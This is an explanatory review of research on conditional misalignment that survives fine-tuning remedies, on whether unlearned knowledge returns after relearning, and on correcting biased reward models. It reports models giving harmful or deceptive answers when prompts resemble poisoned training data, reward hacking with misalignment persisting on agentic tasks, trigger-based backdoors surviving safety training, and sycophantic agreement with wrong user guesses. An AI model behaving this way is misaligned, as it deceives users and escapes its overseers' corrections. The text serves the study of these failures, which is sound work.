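In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three common remedies. Each made the models look normal on standard questions but could leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resembled the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

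One of the experiments follows the order of conditioning and extinction. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with helpful and harmless answers. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted the misaligned answers. After 10,000 conversations there were almost none. When the researchers also told the model to write each answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like a coding task, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. GPT-4o with no fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

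The old behaviour therefore returned with the context, as in renewal, but only rarely. The researchers trained three models and collected 100 answers from each model to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The effect was concentrated in two of the questions. They found the same pattern with a different set of harmless data and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data in a single training set. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. With 90% insecure code, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1% of the time in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code.

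The order of training probably explains much of the difference. In a mixed set, the insecure code keeps reinforcing the bad behaviour while the conversations train the model not to show it elsewhere. This resembles relabelling only one domain in the two-weight example. When the conversations came after the insecure code, no data supported the old behaviour, and the correction spread to coding prompts too. The rate under the coding instruction rose with the share of insecure code, so a model trained only on insecure code would presumably have reached at least 25%. If so, the later conversations removed more than 98% of the misalignment detectable with this instruction.

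Conditional misalignment can also depend on the subject of a prompt instead of its format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes: 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original on a test of truthfulness. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The question about making money quickly got misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when it mentioned the maritime industry.

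Inoculation prompting, another remedy, aims to prevent the bad behaviour from spreading. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the behaviour seem expected, and they leave it out when they deploy the model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as evil. Afterwards, even harmless instructions, such as one to be direct and honest, could bring out misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned on secure code.

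The details of training affected how much misalignment remained. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, when the researchers repeated the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% of the time if it had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written-out reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

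It is hard to know in advance which prompts will bring the behaviour back. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation to stop GPT-4.1 from adopting a Hitler persona. An instruction that meant the opposite of the training instruction could still bring the persona out, as could instructions that shared only a few words with it. A developer who doesn't know which examples were harmful is unlikely to guess such prompts. The researchers also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger and found that the behaviour could survive several kinds of later safety training.

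Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data changes the model's general tendencies and also ties some tendencies to features of the training prompts. The remedies reduce the general change but may leave some of the context-specific change intact. The two changes resemble the two weights in the earlier reward-model example. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fairly small datasets, so they do not show how large the effect would be after reinforcement learning.

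### Context-dependent misalignment after RLHF

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that more misaligned behaviour remained in a training process closer to that of a commercial model. The models had learned reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and had become misaligned in other ways too. MacDiarmid and colleagues then used prompts that resembled ordinary chats to give them safety training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy learns from a reward model's scores.

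Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of just answering questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. The 70% was the highest result among several tests, so the typical figure may have been lower.

This result is closer to the problem of correcting a flawed reward model than the insecure-code experiments are. When developers retrain a policy with a corrected reward model, the new scores directly affect only the policy's answers to the training prompts. Whether the old behaviour also disappears elsewhere depends on how far the correction generalises, and here it generalised poorly from chats to agentic tasks.

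### Context as a spurious correlation

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, explain conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation, like those that image classifiers learn. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. To limit the damage, they mixed in general safety data (ordinary requests with good answers), equal in number to 20% of the bad examples. In such a mixture, a sentence about the user's medical situation appears only before bad medical advice, so the model can learn to link bad answers to that situation, whatever the user then asks.

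Their remedy breaks this link. They replaced half of the safety examples with copies of the other half, adding a sentence from one of the training prompts to each copy and leaving the good answer unchanged. They then asked the model general questions, each preceded by one sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field, such as law or medicine. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned.

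| Training data | Sentence before the question? | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | Yes | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| With general safety data | No | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| With general safety data | Yes | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| With safety data that include everyday sentences | Yes | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| With safety data that include sentences from the training prompts | Yes | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

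In a standard test without the added sentence, general safety data would appear to have nearly solved the problem. Copying safety examples without adding a sentence did not help (22.1%, 39.8% and 59.1%), so the benefit came from showing good answers after a description of the user's situation. Sentences from everyday conversations provided about three quarters of the benefit, even though they were unrelated to the bad advice.

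The remedy did not remove what the bad examples had taught. When Mai and Kaczér asked directly for security, legal or medical advice, more than 92% of the answers were still misaligned. This was intended, because a company that offers fine-tuning can't know which of its customers' data are harmful and doesn't want to undo legitimate training. But a developer who wants to correct an error can end up with a model that passes tests with related sentences and still has the original fault. The study used one language model and one AI judge. It also mixed the good and bad examples throughout training, so the results don't show how well the added sentences would work as a later correction.

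### Relearning some associations restores others

Old learning can also return when a network trains again, even on material unrelated to what comes back. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small network 100 associations between random strings of ten binary digits. After 1,300 passes through the data, the network had learned them all perfectly. They then trained it on five new associations, which damaged its memory of the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the old associations. Early in retraining, its errors on the other 50 fell nearly as much as its errors on the retrained ones. The result held even when they retrained it on only 10 and tested it on the other 90.

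Because the associations were random, the 10 retrained ones carried no information about the other 90. The improvement on the other 90 must have depended on what the first training had left in the weights. Hinton and Plaut explain that each association is spread over many connections. Learning the five new associations had moved the weights away from their old values, and retraining on any of the old associations pushed all the weights back towards those values.

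A simpler network shows how this works. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, it once knew associations A and B, and random noise has since disturbed every weight. If the two input patterns have the same length as vectors, a small gradient step on A reduces the expected squared error on B by

cos²θ × (the reduction from the same size of step on B itself)

where θ is the angle between the two input patterns. If each input is 0 or 1 at random, cos θ is about 0.5, so practising A gives B about a quarter of the benefit of practising B directly. Retraining on many associations adds up these small benefits. If the patterns are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and B gains nothing.

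The formula assumes that the damage to the weights was random. But when developers correct an error, they move the weights in directions set by the correction data. Later training is most likely to undo the correction if it moves the weights in similar directions, which can happen when its examples resemble the correction data in form.

Hinton and Plaut also gave each connection a second, fast-changing weight that decayed towards zero. Retraining on a few old associations made the fast weights temporarily cancel the new learning, so the old associations returned. As the fast weights decayed, the new associations came back. The network could switch between two sets of associations without losing either, much as an animal whose response has been extinguished can respond to the same cue in two ways.

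### Unlearned material that returns

Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private information or copyrighted text. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, so, as with extinction, the question is whether the old learning is gone. Researchers use further training, which they call relearning, to measure how much of the material the model still stores.

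Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, gave the language model Yi-6B 100 successive requests to forget sets of scientific abstracts and computer code. In one setting, accuracy on the material to be forgotten fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, then rose to 80.0% after brief fine-tuning on the same material. This alone is weak evidence that the model had retained the material, because the fine-tuning could have taught it again.

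The model's accuracy on other material, which the researchers wanted it to keep, is more informative because the fine-tuning did not include that material. Unlearning had reduced this accuracy from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the same fine-tuning restored it to 65.0%, so the unlearning had apparently disrupted the model's general ability without destroying it. A learning rate six times as high made the loss permanent but left the model useless, with accuracy on both kinds of material falling to zero and recovering to only about 2%.

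Retraining a model on harmless data that leave out the forgotten material is a better test of whether the model still stores it. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, with relearning texts that ranged from closely related to meaningless filler, and concluded that closely related texts brought back the most forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that the closely related sets were also larger in some cases, so the models trained on them for more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best result for each, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. In models that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, filler text brought back about as much as text about the character.

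Yoon and colleagues think that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic in bringing back what a model has forgotten. They took a model trained on facts about 200 fictitious authors, made it forget ten of the authors, and compared two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. One used questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces, occupations and other details. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model was meant to have forgotten how to answer. The questions about different authors brought back the forgotten names more consistently. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, those questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none.

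This is strong evidence that the names were still stored. The authors are fictitious, so the model could hardly have guessed their full names, and the questions that worked did not contain them. Questions about the forgotten authors were less effective, even though they contained some of the names. Yoon and colleagues found that fine-tuning on similarly worded questions changes the weights in nearly the same directions as fine-tuning on the forgotten questions would. They also found that the forgotten material was much less likely to return if it had been reworded in varied ways before unlearning. Extinction in varied contexts has a similar benefit, probably because in both cases the correction is less tied to one kind of situation.

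### Neurons that hide the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the source of the suppression in individual neurons. They multiplied each neuron's activity by the effect that a small change in that activity would have on the probability of the old answer. The result is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it suppresses it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. They found that common unlearning methods mainly increased the negative influences and left much of the positive influence in place.

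In the formula used earlier for extinction, prediction = E − g × I, these unlearning methods mostly raise I instead of lowering E. Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, penalises any growth in negative influence during unlearning, so training has to reduce the support for the answer instead. They compared it with six existing methods on facts about celebrities, using a small Llama model and a small Qwen model.

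Each method had brought accuracy on the forgotten facts down to 0%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to those facts. With the six existing methods, accuracy rose to between 14% and 33% in Llama and between 18% and 64% in Qwen. With SSIUU, it rose to 13% in both models. In a second test, they fine-tuned the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. With the existing methods, accuracy rose to between 18% and 68% in Llama and between 23% and 53% in Qwen. With SSIUU, it rose to 15% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

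Some of these rises may not be recovered knowledge. The researchers set unlearning to stop at 33% accuracy, apparently because random guessing would score about that. A model that goes from 0% to 20% might only have stopped avoiding the right answer and started to guess. The 64% in Qwen is much harder to explain this way. The measurements of individual neurons are also approximate, because each one estimates the effect of a small change rather than of removing the neuron. The two kinds of evidence agree, however, and SSIUU's better results suggest that it matters whether a method reduces the old support or only opposes it.

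### Forgetting that mostly lasts

Some unlearning methods largely resist relearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. The answers were specific names, dates or places. The researchers paraphrased each question many ways, with and without other questions and answers before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time.

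Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer the chosen questions with "No idea" while keeping its output on related questions close to the original. Other methods can do this too, but they often start with large changes that damage the model. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal. At first, q is close to zero. The total size of the gradient at the output is 2(1 − q) with a standard training loss and q(1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q) with JensUn's loss. At q = 0.01, these are 1.98 and about 0.05. JensUn's early changes are therefore small, so the researchers could train for longer without making the model much worse at other tasks.

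The original Llama model answered 76% of the questions correctly by this strict test. The table shows the percentage of facts the model could still produce after 400 steps of unlearning and after further fine-tuning.

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated data | After fine-tuning on related questions the model should still answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1 | 48 | 53 |
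| KL-Div | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff and KL-Div reduced accuracy almost to zero, but unrelated fine-tuning restored more than half of the original performance. JensUn appeared equally successful before relearning, and its effect lasted much better. RMU's results also changed little after unrelated fine-tuning, although it had removed less knowledge to begin with. Low accuracy immediately after unlearning is therefore a poor predictor of how well the unlearning will last.

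JensUn's durability depended on the number of unlearning steps. After 200 steps instead of 400, fine-tuning on related questions brought accuracy back to 23%. In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics. Accuracy on the other three topics was 5% after 200 steps of fine-tuning and 15% after 1,000. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, which can reveal knowledge that other methods have hidden, did not bring back the forgotten facts.

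Xu and colleagues also found a case of fairly durable forgetting, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and unrelated fine-tuning raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the material to be kept also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. In a separate run with different settings, fine-tuning on part of the material to be kept raised accuracy on the forgotten material from 37.8% to 46.9%.

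These results show that unlearned facts do not always return after harmless fine-tuning, but they do not prove that the facts were erased. JensUn teaches the model to refuse, and a strong enough refusal, like very strong inhibition in extinction, might survive later training while the fact remains stored. The case for erasure would be more convincing with evidence that the internal support for an answer had also disappeared, which is the kind of evidence Yang and colleagues looked for.

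### Comparison with a model that never learned the material

To tell recovery from new learning, researchers need a control model that never learned the material and receives the same later training, like the naive group in tests of rapid reacquisition. Suppose a model made to unlearn the material rises from 0% to 40% accuracy after fine-tuning. If the control rises from 0% to 35%, most of the gain came from the fine-tuning or from guessing, and only about 5 points are evidence that anything was still stored.

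Hu and colleagues describe a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data as the "gold standard" for judging unlearning. Retraining a large language model this way is usually too expensive, and researchers often lack the original training data. Yoon and colleagues state that if unlearning has worked, harmless fine-tuning should not bring back the forgotten material in the unlearned model, just as it should not in the retrained one.

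The control is much easier to make when researchers add the material themselves. In the experiment with fictitious authors, they could fine-tune the same starting model on only the 190 authors it was meant to remember, then give it the same later training. Dubiński and colleagues had also added the insecure code themselves. GPT-4o without that training gave no misaligned answers, so the 0.41%, though small, can be attributed to the insecure code with some confidence.

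The control would also help to interpret low scores. Singh and colleagues counted a fact as remembered if any of about 30 attempts produced the right answer. A model with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would appear to remember about 3% of the facts. JensUn's 3% after relearning could therefore reflect either remaining knowledge or chance.

As the two-weight example showed, a corrected model that relearns no faster than the control may still contain the old error. Researchers therefore also need to test it in contexts that the correction did not cover.

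## What happens when flawed reward models are corrected

Correcting a reward model that favours long answers can go wrong in three ways. The old error may return, so that the model rewards length again when the prompts or answers change. The correction may overshoot, so that the model marks down long answers even where people want the detail. Or the preference for length may disappear while the policy finds another feature to exploit, such as a confident tone, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Developers need to know which has happened, because more training against length helps if the old error has returned but makes an overshoot worse.

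### Fine-tuning on answers with an added flaw

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to an extinction experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by further training reward models that already had the errors. They studied four reward models trained on the same preference data, and five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and people judged 100 of the pairs. The researchers then measured how often a reward model picked the answer with more of the feature (skew) and how often it disagreed with the human majority (miscalibration).

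The original training data explain some of the errors. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. The reward models relied on such features more than people did. On the constructed pairs, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They kept the original label, so a plain answer now beat a worse answer full of jargon. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these comparisons mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and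 scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

Almost all of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness, where it fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had already favoured flattery less often than people did and lists about as often.

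The design of the new comparisons makes overshooting likely. Suppose a reward model gives the better answer q points more for quality and gives the worse answer w points for its jargon. The loss is −log sigmoid(q − w). With q at 1, the loss is 0.31 when w is 0 and 0.13 when w is −1, so training keeps lowering w after the error is gone. If jargon appeared equally often in the better and worse answers, the loss would be lowest at w = 0. The ordinary comparisons in the mixture probably limited the overshoot, because some of their winning answers also had the feature.

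The results do not show whether fine-tuning erased the errors or suppressed them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the corrected models on pairs made with the same kind of rewriting as the training pairs, so a correction that worked only on rewritten answers would have scored equally well. They measured overall usefulness with RewardBench, which they call a coarse measure, rather than by training a policy.

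### Penalties that change as the policy trains

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, but a policy in training may exploit features that nobody thought to list. Baldo and colleagues therefore looked for errors in the policy's own answers. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent answers every five training steps, along with the scores the reward model gave them. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above their group's average, and writes a description of each habit that a second language model can check. Policy training then uses the reward

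adjusted score = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the answer).

During training, each review adds at most one habit to the list, and the system drops a habit when no answer in a step's sample shows it.

The experiments compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone, using counselling replies and short stories. Outside benchmarks scored quality from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 150 to 200 of a 200-step run.

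| Task | Training signal | Best quality score | Late quality score | Late reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the policy ended with higher reward model scores but lower-quality outputs. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. For example, the share of reasoning texts naming the online forum that the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

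Language models played the patients and judged quality, so the benchmarks are themselves a proxy. The main judge was also the model that proposed the penalties, but two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and also gave Dynalize the higher final score.

The penalties leave the reward model unchanged, so they suppress its errors without removing them. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones continued at low rates, and their penalties stayed on the list. A fixed penalty would have this effect if it were smaller than the reward for some habits. For example, a habit that the reward model gives 0.8 points still gains 0.3 after a penalty of 0.5.

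The stories run also had a small relapse. The system listed excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and listed it again at step 45. The policy had probably gone back to long stories once they were no longer penalized, although the system may also have dropped the penalty too early because one sample happened to contain no long story. A new policy trained on the same reward model without the penalties would likely show the old habits in full.

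### Retraining the reward model on the habits it rewarded

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether they could use the list of habits to repair the counselling reward model itself. They paired answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer showed none of the listed habits and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the other showed at least one habit. They added these comparisons, about 15,000 in total, to the roughly 30,000 in the original training set. Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

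When they trained a policy on the new reward model, quality again rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. They report that the habits in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones, but the two lists suggest that all three kinds of failure occurred.

Some old errors seem to have survived. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same name. At least six of the 15 habits on the new list describe things already on the old one, such as repeating the patient's words before asking a question or offering a menu of options. Another entry on the new list describes replies that end the conversation with a word or two and no warmth. This may be an overcorrection, because many habits on the first list made replies longer, and the new comparisons always put those habits in the losing answer. Other entries look new, such as asking patients what they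 noticed during an exercise they have not yet done. The lists do not show how common each habit was, so it is unclear how much of the decline in quality came from old errors.

Baldo and colleagues do not report whether the new reward model started from the old one's weights. Even training from scratch would have left a source of the old errors, because the original comparisons made up two thirds of the training set. In the two-weight example, old labels that stay in the data preserve the old preference. The new comparisons could also carry over errors that nobody had listed, since the old reward model helped choose the winners. If it had an unnoticed preference for exclamation marks, for example, the winning answers would tend to contain more of them.

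### Preferences that come from the base model

Even a reward model that never saw a flawed label can inherit preferences from its base model. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score words that psychologists associate with personal achievement or with relationships as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love".

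To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models before any reward training. The base models, including versions that had received only pretraining, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words. The log of the ratio between two language models' probabilities for an answer is, up to scale, the reward that would turn one model into the other. Christian and colleagues weighted this quantity to ignore very unlikely words, and compared every Gemma model with every Llama model they had. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, so the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama favours "Freedom" over "Love".

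They also trained their own reward models on preference data from different sources and in different amounts, and describe the inherited difference as "surprisingly durable". A preference for freedom over love is not obviously an error, but a reward model could inherit a preference for length or flattery in the same way.

### Removing a direction from the network

Developers can also change a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used null-space projection. The method relies on the idea that a network represents a simple feature, such as length, as a direction in the list of numbers that its last hidden layer produces. They ran a reward model on long and short answers to the same questions, averaged the numbers for each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction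 p. For any new answer with last-layer numbers h, they computed

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

and let the output layer score h′ instead of h. The term p · h measures how far h points along the length direction, and α sets how much of that part to remove. At α = 1, none of it remains. To remove several features, they made the directions perpendicular and subtracted each one.

Suppose h is (5, 0), p is (0.6, 0.8) and the output weights w are (1, 0.5). The original score is 5. Since p · h is 3, the projection subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which scores 2. Leaving h alone and replacing w with w − (w · p) p, or (0.4, −0.3), gives the same score. With a linear output layer, null-space projection therefore has the same effect on scores as editing the output weights, as BIASREDUCER does.

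Fein and colleagues measured length bias with school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. Each reward model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). A model with no length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

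| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after projection | Verbose, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the familiar preference for long answers. It cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they are of similar length, and its 83.7% on verbose answers comes from that preference. The four newer models have the opposite error. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. This is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot confirm the cause.

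The same four models still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, a broader test (correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47). This may be because longer answers are better there. Even so, a model can penalise length on one kind of prompt and reward it on another, and a single overall figure for length bias would not show this.

The projection narrowed the gap in all five models and hardly affected the concise answers. It also affected which answers the models picked in a best-of-N test, where a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 64 answers to each of 807 new mathematics questions, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

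To check whether each network represented length in only one direction, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate long from short answers using the last hidden layer. They then removed the direction it had used and trained a second classifier. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the separation score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. In the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so that network also represented length in other directions, which later training could use.

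### When the error and the useful signal overlap

Projection works less well when the unwanted feature shares a direction with a useful one. Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding the user's guess to a question. Agreeing is useful if the guess is right and harmful if it is wrong. On questions the reward models could answer correctly without the guess, they agreed with a wrong guess between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

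Projecting out the direction for agreement often reduced both agreement with wrong guesses and helpful agreement, meaning agreement with right guesses on questions the model had got wrong alone. On one set of mixed questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong guesses fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its helpful agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On multiple-choice mathematics, the projection raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong guesses from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut its helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%. A classifier could barely separate the two kinds of agreement in the last hidden layer, so projecting out a single direction could not remove only the harmful kind.

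Whether a projection helps can also depend on its strength. The researchers measured whether a reward model favoured answers labelled "high confidence" mainly when those answers were correct. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation started at 0.35 and full projection reduced it to 0.13, removing much of the useful information the label had carried in that model.

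Fein and colleagues found another error that a simple fix did not remove. Each reward model tended to give higher or lower scores to text that a particular language model would be likely to write. Most of these correlations were weak, but one reached 0.37. A classifier could detect the style of the text, but no single direction captured it.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

A correction can also fix the fault it targets but shift the policy towards a different one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as its reward model, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

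As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and on TriviaQA, a set of open questions, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. With λ at 0, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change, not policy training in general.

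One likely reason is that removing hedges shortened answers. At λ = 8, a hedge of a dozen tokens lowers the reward by about one point. The reward model also already favoured unhedged answers. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced this reward model's accuracy by 27 points on average.

Accuracy may also have fallen partly because shorter answers leave less room to work out difficult questions, which would make the result partly an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues classify it as harmful substitution because quality fell and another unwanted feature increased, but their scheme sorts outcomes by what changed, not why.

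### Sorting the outcomes

Their scheme compares the policy trained on the original reward model with the policy trained on the corrected one. It measures the change in the true quality of the policies' answers, meaning what people actually want, and checks whether any unwanted feature besides the targeted one has changed.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
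|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, removing the old error improves quality more than the new error reduces it, so quality scores alone would not reveal the new error. The scheme does not record whether the targeted feature returned, as it might on prompts the correction did not cover, so researchers have to measure that feature separately.

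### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This includes ranking accuracy and correlation with length, and it holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof uses four cases with the same test set, reward model and correction, so every possible score is identical in all four. The outcomes differ only because the developers start from different policies.

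A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy's answers vary in length, confidence and accuracy, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people want only accuracy. The reward model gives one point for each unit of length, and the correction removes that point. As explained earlier, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β). For bell curves and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, this shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. At β = 1, removing the point for length therefore lowers average confidence by its covariance with length (or raises it if the covariance is negative), and the same holds for accuracy.

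| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The covariances are a property of the starting policy's answers, so they cannot be estimated from a test set of other people's answers. The edit to the reward model is the same in every row. Such covariances do occur in real policies. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a penalty on length could also favour flattery, but it did not do so to any significant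 extent in their training experiment.

The theorem shows only that some fixed tests mislead. It also assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If developers sampled the test answers from that policy, they could estimate the covariances and predict small shifts. Public benchmarks are more exposed to this problem because developers use the same answers with many different policies.

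Rankings can also stay the same when the size of the scores changes. Doubling every score leaves every ranking the same but has the same effect on policy training as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Corrections often change the size of scores. In one Skywork model, projecting out the direction for hedging shrank the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. Training on the edited scores at the same β would change a policy much less, and the policy might show fewer bad habits for that reason alone.

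A published method for calibrating scores by length reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on answers pooled across prompts, but it often created a new bias within single prompts. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23. Only differences within a prompt matter when a reward model picks the best of several answers. On the mathematics questions, the share of correct picks by AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after calibration.

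Pooling answers to different questions can hide a bias completely. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one question score 1 and 0, and answers of 300 and 400 tokens to another score 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, but the shorter answer to each question scores one point higher.

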